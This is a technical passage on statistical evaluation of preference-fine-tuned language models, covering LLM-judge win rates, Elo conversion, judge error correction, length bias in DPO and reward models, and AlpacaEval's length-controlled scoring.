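Detecting a small edge between two checkpoints takes more prompts than Arena-Hard has, even with the best baseline, which is one of the checkpoints itself. This direct comparison loses only the prompts on which the judge declares a tie. If one prompt in eight is a tie, about 705 prompts are enough to detect a 55% win rate.

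### When the baseline is too weak

A weak baseline wastes prompts in the same way, because every model beats it nearly every time. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions but compared its models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Mistral 7B Instruct won 96.0% of the time before further training and 95.7% after DPO on 10,000 preference pairs.

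A model that starts at 96% can gain at most 4 points, however much it improves, so this result is weak evidence that DPO changed nothing. The score has plenty of room to fall, and SFT on the preferred answers lowered it to 86.1%. DPO did change scores on other benchmarks, lowering MT-Bench from 7.41 to 7.08 and raising IFEval accuracy from 52.7% to 54.9%.

The same problem affected DMAPO, the method proposed in the paper, which trains on a small set of answers that several judge models rate consistently. It scored 98.0% against text-davinci-003, only 2.5 points above SimPO, a relative of DPO. Yao and colleagues also compared the two methods directly on 129 held-out prompts with GPT-4o as judge. DMAPO won 50.4% of the comparisons, tied 22.5% and lost 27.1%, a win rate of 61.7% with ties counted as half. The prompts were different, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the direct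 test shows an advantage that the weak baseline had reduced to 2.5 points.

### Converting a win rate to Elo

Because a point near 96% represents a bigger difference than a point near 50%, it helps to have a scale without a ceiling. Elo ratings, which come from chess, provide one. A win rate $p$, written as a fraction, corresponds to a rating difference of

$$\Delta_{\text{Elo}} = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

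A win rate of 50% corresponds to an Elo difference of zero, 64% to about 100 points, and 76% to about 200. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units.

The Llama 3 8B SFT model's rise from 6.1% to 16.9% after DPO, mentioned earlier, is nearly 200 points on the Elo scale. The same percentage-point rise from 45% to 55.8% would be only 75 Elo points. Percentage points gained are therefore not a sound basis for ranking methods from papers that start from models of different strength.

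Converting win rates to Elo also magnifies noise near the ends of the scale. With 805 prompts, the standard error at a 50% win rate is 1.8 percentage points, or 12 Elo points. At 96%, it is 0.7 percentage points, but about 31 Elo points. Converting scores measured against a weak baseline therefore makes the differences look larger without making them more certain.

### When preferences are not transitive

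Elo ratings and any comparison through a third model assume that preferences are transitive, meaning if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A judge can violate this assumption by using different criteria for different pairs. For example, given three tiramisu recipes, it might prefer A to B because A is more complete, B to C because B is easier to follow, and C to A because A gets the chilling time wrong.

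Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on about 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles occurred on 21% to 23% of prompts for every group of models. Position bias caused some of the cycles. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging each pair in both orders instead of one chosen at random reduced the share of non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, though some remained on prompts where the order made no difference.

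Averaged over all the prompts, none of the 20 models tested formed a cycle, but the sizes of the differences were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of the time in direct comparison. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 72%. An evaluator using Claude 3 Opus as the baseline would therefore have reported a 4-point advantage for GPT-4 Turbo that the direct comparison did not show. Sampling error on 805 prompts could explain part of that difference, but papers on preference fine-tuning often report gains of about the same size.

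The choice of baseline also affected rankings. When Xu and colleagues ranked the models against two different baselines, only 61% of the models kept the same position on average. With length-controlled scores, comparing every pair of models instead raised the ranking's correlation with Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. Cycles are most common among similar models, and two checkpoints of one model are often very similar, which is another reason to compare checkpoints directly.

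### Correcting the judge with human labels

More prompts and better pairing reduce random error, but they don't help if the judge systematically disagrees with people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a small set of comparisons that people have also labelled. The labels give estimates of two rates. The first, $q_1$, is how often the judge picks $m$ when people prefer $m$. The second, $q_0$, is how often it picks the baseline when people prefer the baseline. If people prefer $m$ on a fraction $\theta$ of prompts, the judge will on average report

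$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.7, perhaps because the judge is biased toward $m$'s style. If people have no overall preference, the raw win rate will still be 60%, and the correction brings it back to 50%. If the judge instead errs equally in both directions, with both rates at 0.8, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, so the raw win rate understates a real gain.

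Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the labelled set. The raw win rates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide because the uncertainty in $q_1$ and $q_0$ carries over into the corrected score and the division magnifies it.

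In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, a raw score of 60% on 805 prompts, and 200 human labels split equally between the two kinds of case, the corrected interval is about ±11 points. Estimating the win rate directly from those 200 labels, without a judge, would give about ±7 points. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge with equal error rates must agree with people on at least 85% of comparisons before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the direct one. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the task was easier.

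Another approach starts from the human labels and uses the judge to reduce their noise. Say people prefer $m$ on 54% of 200 labelled prompts, while the judge prefers it on 60% of those prompts but on 57% of the whole benchmark. The labelled prompts seem to favour $m$ slightly, so the evaluator lowers the 54% by some fraction of the 3-point difference. The fraction depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Zhou, Song and Zanette found that this method needed up to 12.2% fewer human labels for the same precision, or 24.8% fewer with a judge fine-tuned on human preferences. The reduction is modest, but a poor judge does little harm because the method gives its verdicts almost no weight.

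Correction is riskier when an evaluator scores two models separately and applies the same error rates to both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. In the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates increased that deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the resulting error. When the rates were estimated separately for each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from −64 to 53 points.

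Preference fine-tuning could easily cause this mismatch, since it changes the length and style of a model's answers, and the judge may make different mistakes on the changed answers. A developer who scores the SFT and DPO checkpoints separately therefore needs human labels for both. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if the rates differ. When the judge compares the two checkpoints directly, one set of labels on pairs of their answers is enough.

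## Why preference fine-tuning makes answers longer

Preference fine-tuning often lengthens a model's answers. If the judge favors longer answers more than their content justifies (length bias), the win rate rises even when the answers are no better. The increase in length usually starts with the preference data, and both reward models and DPO can amplify it.

### Preferred answers are often longer

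The length difference between preferred and rejected answers in the training data can be small. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured it in two datasets of human preferences. In a set of dialogues from Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. DPO models trained on these datasets still wrote answers about twice as long, well outside the usual range of the data.

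Synthetic preference data can favor longer answers much more strongly. One common recipe takes the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, and in 87% of pairs from Gemma 2 27B and 9B. The share was only 48% for OLMo 2 7B and 1B, so the bias depends on which models write the answers.

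The increase in length also depends on how the preference pairs are labeled. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o with labels from the rule that the larger model's answer is better. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the model's answers were about 200 characters longer after DPO on GPT-4o's labels than after DPO on the rule's labels.

### Reward models learn length as a shortcut

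A reward model has to infer from the pairs alone what made one answer better, and length is one of the easiest differences to pick up. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets:

- WebGPT has about 20,000 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, ranked by upvotes.
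- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies, which a model wrote under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful.

Always guessing that the longer answer was preferred would be right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, which is not far above chance. Yet the reward models' scores for different answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

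To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each pair of answers during training. On most pairs, the models gave the two answers similar scores. In the pairs they confidently got right, the preferred answer was usually the longer one, while in those they confidently got wrong, it was usually the shorter one. A few easy, length-biased pairs may therefore have strongly influenced the models.

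Balancing the data, so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one, had mixed results. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, and the reward model still picked the preferred answer 62% of the time, down from 70%. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 53%, which suggests that the reward model had learned little apart from length.

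Whether length becomes a shortcut to high reward depends on which quality the preference labels measure. Brief refusals are often harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Reinforcement learning with that model did not lengthen the answers.

Newer reward models can be biased either towards long answers or against them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older model favoured verbose answers, while several recent ones penalised them and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a correct one. The developers of the recent models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes the training of a corporate assistant, reports the opposite bias. DPO raised the average answer length from 1,388 to 2,064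 tokens on a Russian version of Arena-Hard, and the developers attributed this to their reward model's bias towards verbose answers.

### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues then used their reward models to train seven-billion-parameter Llama models with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They compared these models' answers with those of the SFT models on 500 held-out prompts per dataset, using a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models.

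| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

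To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. If PPO had only made answers longer, they would have moved into higher bins, but the reward within each bin would have stayed the same. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, which is the 2% of the overall gain shown in the table.

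These shares are rough because, on WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training fell into the same bins. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which kept the lengths closer together. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may also be high because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

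The next experiment replaced the learned reward with a formula, $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 117 tokens earns 0.75 whatever it contains. Models trained this way won about as often as those trained on preferences. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so sampling error could explain the differences between the two. The win rates of ordinary PPO are therefore poor evidence that the models learned anything from the preferences besides length.

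Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, the result won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Those answers were longer than the ones from the models trained on length alone (141 tokens against 118 on WebGPT, and 117 against 98 on RLCD), so training for length must have changed something besides length.

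Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model kept the length-trained models from simply padding their answers. Padding and repetition are improbable under the SFT model, so adding description may have incurred a smaller penalty. Results without the penalty support this explanation. The length-trained models' win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though their answers grew to more than 160 tokens.

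### Why long answers weigh more in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it lengthened answers on the same three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, for example. Part of the reason may lie in its loss. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ in the DPO loss is a sum with one term per token:

$$\Delta(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

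Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it.

Suppose one tiramisu recipe has 400 tokens and another has 100, and an update makes every token in both about 1% more likely. Each term is then 0.01, so $\Delta$ is 4 for the long recipe and 1 for the short one. If the labeller preferred the long recipe and $\beta$ is 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (4 - 1)$, or 0.3, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554. If the labeller preferred the short recipe, the same update raises the loss to 0.854, even though it favours neither recipe token by token.

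Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this makes DPO overestimate the reward of long preferred answers and underestimate that of short ones. But the effect has no fixed direction. If the update had made every token 1% less likely, the loss would have fallen for the short recipe instead. The sum gives long answers more weight, but whether that leads to longer answers depends largely on the data.

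Preference fine-tuning can also shorten answers when the preferred answers are short. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the preferred answer was the shorter one in 68% of pairs. After DPO, the model's answers had a median length of 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Training on pairs whose two answers were nearly equal in length still shortened the model's answers, because the preferred colloquial style tends to be brief.

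The length-normalized loss divides each sum by the number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\Delta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\Delta(y_l)\right)\right]$$

In the example both averages are 0.01, so they cancel and the loss stays at 0.693 whichever recipe the labeller preferred. If the preferred recipe's tokens instead become 2% more likely and the rejected recipe's 1%, the averages differ by 0.01, and the loss falls by the same amount whichever recipe is longer. The ordinary loss would rise if the preferred recipe were the short one, since $100 \times 0.02$ is less than $400 \times 0.01$. Averages are much smaller than sums, so $\beta$ has to be larger. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses this loss with $\beta$ set to 5.

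Length normalization helps in some cases but not others. When Lambert and colleagues tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO for Tülu 3, only length-normalized DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall. But *SimPO* (2024) found that normalization clearly benefited DPO in just one setting, where the preference data had a strong length bias. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that normalizing its own variant of DPO lowered its scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Some of these differences could arise because dividing by length also weakens the pull towards the reference model unless the developer raises $\beta$.

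### Length control in Olmo 3

A developer can also remove the bias from the data. *Olmo 3* reports a strong length bias in its unfiltered preference pairs. The preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs that matched a large model's answer with a small model's. For its non-reasoning models, the Olmo team dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

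After DPO on the filtered data, the model wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on some benchmarks, especially the mathematics tests AIME and MATH. The team's own testers almost always preferred this model to the version without length control, and the team chose usability over higher scores.

During reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model overtook the model that had previously scored higher. It also improved more steadily, while runs from the other model tended to show signs of instability earlier. The team conjectures that the limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer during the seven-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning favoured a model that used fewer tokens to say the same thing.

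The lower mathematics scores matter for any claim of transfer because a program checks the final answer on MATH, so a judge's length bias cannot explain why longer answers scored higher. The extra tokens probably let the model work through the problem. Such a gain is real, but it requires more reading from the user and more computation from the developer.

### Training methods that correct for length

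Several methods change the DPO loss. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out that the loss changes more steeply with the probability of the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. DPO therefore mainly raises the preferred answer's probability when that answer is longer. When the preferred answer is shorter, DPO mainly lowers the rejected answer's probability, which need not make short answers more common. Their method gives less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer, and it produced answers that were 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's and scored better.

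Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, address the same difference in slopes, though they note that it disappears when they measure log-probabilities instead of probabilities. As training makes the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one, DPO's slope for the preferred answer becomes shallower than its slope for the rejected answer. AdaDPO compensates by multiplying $\beta$ for the preferred answer by a factor that grows with the gap between the answers, up to a cap.

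Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and AdaDPO, using the same 16 combinations of settings for each. AdaDPO produced shorter answers than DPO in 12 of the combinations and a higher length-controlled win rate in 13. In the best runs, the length-controlled win rate was 48.3% for AdaDPO and 46.4% for DPO, a difference about as large as the standard error of 1.8 points. DPO's best run made answers about 2% shorter than the starting model's, so that run had no length growth for AdaDPO to correct.

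*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a parameter to the loss for labellers' bias towards long answers, defined as those with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. A pair has less effect on training when the long answer wins, because part of the win is attributed to this bias, and more effect when the short answer wins. If the parameter is 0.8, roughly the value it reached in the smaller model tested, and the model being trained does not yet favour either answer, the pair's weight is 0.31 when the long answer wins and 0.69 when the short one does. DPO would give the pair a weight of 0.5 in both cases.

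Ferrara and colleagues trained models on MultiPref, which has about 31,000 judgments from 227 human annotators. DPO lengthened the average answer by 96 tokens for a model with half a billion parameters and by 68 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in both models.

They also tested older methods. R-DPO, by Park and colleagues, adjusts for the difference in length with a fixed coefficient. SamPO, by Lu and colleagues, compares the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each answer. Group-DRO reweights groups of annotators and was not designed for length. A reward model served as the judge, with these results for the Llama model:

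| Method | Average tokens | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 310 | 4.85 |
| R-DPO | 317 | 5.73 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 344 | 6.10 |
| BA-DPO, one bias per annotator | 347 | 6.10 |
| DPO | 378 | 6.52 |
| Group-DRO | 381 | 6.49 |
| SamPO | 383 | 6.70 |

The judge ranked the methods almost exactly in order of answer length, with only DPO and Group-DRO, which nearly tied, out of order. BA-DPO may have scored lower than DPO because its answers were worse or only because they were shorter, and Ferrara and colleagues say that the two explanations cannot be separated. The pattern was weaker in the smaller model, where SamPO wrote the longest answers but scored below DPO.

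Ferrara and colleagues therefore also used a measure that needs no judge. They checked whether each trained model predicted the annotators' choices more accurately on pairs that differed clearly in length than on other pairs. With DPO, the gap in accuracy was 13 percentage points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger, and BA-DPO reduced it to between 0 and 5. R-DPO removed more tokens than BA-DPO, but its gap was −4 points at both sizes, which suggests that it overcorrected and favoured the shorter answer.

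### When the longer answer is better

All of these corrections risk removing something useful. A recipe that gives the chilling time is longer than one that omits it, and a labeller who prefers it isn't necessarily biased. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained models to answer questions about news articles. The model trained with ordinary DPO gave answers of about 15 words, while the one trained with the paper's method gave answers of about 200. On the 443 questions that only the wordier model got right, the facts it recalled before answering usually contained the answer. With further training, though, the same model began to repeat a sentence until it reached the length limit.

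The gain from preference fine-tuning does not always disappear when answers are of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, first on AlpacaEval and then against baseline answers of similar length. At least two thirds of the gain in win rate remained for each model. It shrank from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 6.5 to 5.1 for the 13-billion one and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70-billion one. Singhal and colleagues also found a case where shorter answers won. On Stack, PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons.

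Preference labels alone cannot show how much length to remove. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if all annotators favour long answers equally, their votes look the same whether long answers are better or the annotators are biased. BA-DPO by default treats the shared preference as bias, which would be a mistake if the longer answers were more useful. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the dataset, and Ferrara and colleagues suggest a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased.

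## Correcting a win rate for length

When preference fine-tuning makes answers both better and longer, a raw win rate reflects both changes. The length-controlled win rate is meant to separate them by estimating what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data showed a preference for long answers similar to the judge's. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues found that models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

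### The regression behind the score

The correction starts from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\big(d_x / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

As before, $m$ is the evaluated model, $b$ is the baseline, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

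The model term is $m$'s general advantage over the baseline, whatever the prompt and whatever the lengths of the answers.

In the length term, $d_x$ is the length of $m$'s answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences across prompts. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the verdicts on $m$ vary with length. The function $\tanh$ is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1, so lengthening an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's has little further effect.

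The instruction term allows for some prompts being harder than others. In this term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how closely $m$'s results follow that difficulty. If the baseline is unusually good at coding, for example, the term can account for $m$ losing more often on coding prompts. Including the term makes the other estimates more precise.

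Suppose the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.2 and $\phi_m$ is 0.8. On a prompt where $m$'s answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1)$, or 0.61. The terms sum to 0.41, which gives $m$ a predicted 60% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero leaves −0.2, which gives 45%. The regression therefore predicts that the judge would prefer $m$'s answer as written, but the baseline's if the two were equally long. The raw figure would rise only to 64% if $m$'s answer were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, and would fall to 31% if it were one standard deviation shorter, but the corrected figure would stay at 45%.

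The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected probabilities over the benchmark's $N$ prompts:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_{x_i}\big)$$

Like an ordinary win rate, the length-corrected win rate is 50% when a model is compared with itself, and swapping the two models turns $w$ into $100 - w$ because every term in the regression changes sign.

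### Fitting it

Dubois and colleagues had verdicts for more than 120 models on 805 prompts each. They first fitted one regression to all the models together, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at one, to estimate each prompt's difficulty. They then held those difficulties fixed and fitted the remaining coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

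This means that $\phi_m$ comes entirely from differences between prompts within one model's results. If the judge favours $m$ more often on prompts where $m$ writes more than the baseline, $\phi_m$ is positive. That pattern could come from length bias, but it would also appear if $m$ wrote more on subjects it handled well. If training has made nearly all of $m$'s answers longer than the baseline's, the data contain few prompts with answers of equal length, so the corrected score is partly an extrapolation.

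A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting answers to a few characters wherever the model does badly. Losses would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw score was 3.7% but the corrected score was 25.9%. They added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which reduced the corrected score to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of models that had not been manipulated.

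### The original tests

A score that depends less on length should change less when a model is told to be brief or detailed. Dubois and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo once with an instruction to be as concise as possible and once with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. Its raw score against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its corrected score from 41.9% to 51.6%.

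The correction worked less well for some other models. Claude 2.1's corrected score still rose from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the detailed one. The test cannot show whether this rise came from remaining length bias, from better answers that deserved a higher score, or from both.

Length control also changed which models led the leaderboard. The biggest falls in rank were among open models that had been through preference fine-tuning, while proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, tended to rise. These are three of the open systems that fell and two proprietary models that rose:

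| System | Average characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel Mistral, DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| Contextual AI Mistral, KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| Yi 34B with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 |

KTO is another preference fine-tuning method, and PairRM is a model that ranks answers. The GPT-4 Turbo baseline averaged 2,049 characters; all three open systems wrote more than that, and both proprietary models wrote less. Correcting for length moved the Snorkel system from 6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to 10 points behind. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. The table does not show how much of any system's improvement came from length, because it lacks corrected scores for the same systems before preference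 fine-tuning.

### Agreement with Arena since 2024

The main argument for the correction was that it made AlpacaEval's ranking more like Arena's. In early 2024, it raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98, but the evidence was not conclusive, since a bootstrap test of the increase gave a p-value of 0.07.

Xu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from the correction when they compared 20 models with Arena's style-controlled ranking, which adjusts for length and formatting in the human votes. But *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) found that the correction no longer helped with a set of 23 models that included newer ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

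| Arena ranking used for comparison | Models | Correlation, raw | Correlation, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 38 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| September 2024, style-controlled | 20 | 0.814 | 0.950 |
| April 2025 | 23 | 0.839 | 0.815 |
| April 2025, style-controlled | 23 | 0.761 | 0.746 |

With only 23 models, the small decreases in the last two rows are weak evidence that the correction does harm. Both versions of AlpacaEval also agree less with Arena than they used to, and this change is larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder for the benchmark to rank. In their sample, Gemma 2 9B had a higher corrected score than Llama 3.1 405B, 44.9% against 39.2%, although Arena placed it 52 positions lower. The raw scores, 29.1% and 33.6%, put the two models in the same order as Arena.

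Xiao and colleagues, among others, still cite the figure of 0.98 as a reason to trust length-controlled scores. That figure applies to models from early 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

### Simpler corrections

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives that users of AlpacaEval had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is the simple average of the evaluated model's win rate on prompts where it wrote the longer answer and its win rate on prompts where it wrote the shorter one. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw score by a function of the average difference in length.

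| Score | Points gained by truncating bad answers | Variation across verbosity prompts | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

The second column of figures is the standard deviation of a model's scores under the concise, standard and detailed prompts, relative to their size.

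Length balancing is easy to understand but becomes unreliable when one of the two groups is small, which is likely after preference fine-tuning. Suppose a DPO model writes the longer answer on 700 of 805 prompts and wins 60% of those, but wins only 45% of the other 105. Its raw win rate is 58% and its length-balanced win rate is 52.5%. Balancing gives the 105 prompts half the weight, which raises the standard error from 1.7 to 2.6 points. Length normalization avoids this problem and resisted truncation best, but the result is no longer a win rate. For instance, swapping the two models does not generally give scores that add up to 100%.

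A third option is to keep only the prompts where the two answers are already similar in length. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) did this for recent models on AlpacaEval's prompts, keeping answers within 25% of the baseline's length. As a second check, Ayyagari fitted a simple logistic regression on length for each model and used its prediction at equal length. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

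Surprisingly, all three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller model wrote longer answers, but it stayed ahead after either correction. The judges also ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter, but on prompts where the answers were similar in length, Gemini and Sonnet put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead.

The two checks can also rank models differently. With Haiku as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the prompts with similar lengths, but Flash scored higher under the regression, at 86.3% to 85.4%. The first check may use different prompts for each model, so it can favour a model whose prompts happen to be easier. When the two corrections disagree about a small difference, a developer should not claim a gain from either.

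### What the correction does to a training gain

Length control doesn't always shrink a gain that came with longer answers. When Xiao and colleagues applied DPO to an SFT model built on Llama 3 8B, the average answer grew from 976 to 1,644 characters. The raw win rate rose by 10.4 points, from 4.0% to 14.4%, while the length-corrected rate rose by 10.8 points from 6.1%.

Both checkpoints gave shorter responses than the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, so the correction raised both scores. But it reduced the gain on the Elo scale from about 240 points to about 200. A percentage point of win rate corresponds to more Elo points when the win rate is near zero.

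For an SFT model built on Mistral 7B, correcting for length enlarged the gain from DPO in both absolute and relative terms. DPO raised the raw score from 5.3% to 10.6% and the corrected score from 5.3% to 12.9%. The correction did not change the SFT model's score, even though its answers were less than half as long as the baseline's, probably because its fitted length coefficient was close to zero, while the DPO model's was not. Because each checkpoint has its own coefficient, a difference between two corrected scores can partly reflect a difference between their coefficients.

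Comparing the two checkpoints directly avoids this problem. With the SFT model as the baseline, a single regression estimates what the DPO model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the SFT model's, which is the relevant comparison for a claim about training. The published prompt difficulties were estimated with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, so the developer would have to omit the instruction term or re-estimate it.

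Training methods can also rank differently on raw and corrected scores. Xiao and colleagues proposed POET, which cuts both answers in each preference pair to the length of the shorter one before training. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average answer was 1,615 characters long with POET and 1,998 with ordinary DPO. POET had the higher corrected score (70.4% vs. 65.9%) but the lower raw score (58.2% vs. 63.3%), and its raw score on Arena-Hard was also lower (29.1% vs. 36.3%).

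Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw scores on AlpacaEval to the judge's preference for long answers. The same preference may explain the result on Arena-Hard, but its prompts are mostly technical problems, where a shorter answer is more likely to leave out something the user needed. POET also shortened Gemma 2 9B's answers, but that model's Arena-Hard score barely changed.

### When extra length deserves credit

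Like the training methods that correct for length, the regression can remove credit for useful content, because it uses only the number of characters. If DPO teaches a model to add helpful details and the judge's preference is strongest where the model added most, $\phi_m$ will be large and the correction will remove much of the gain, even though users get better answers.

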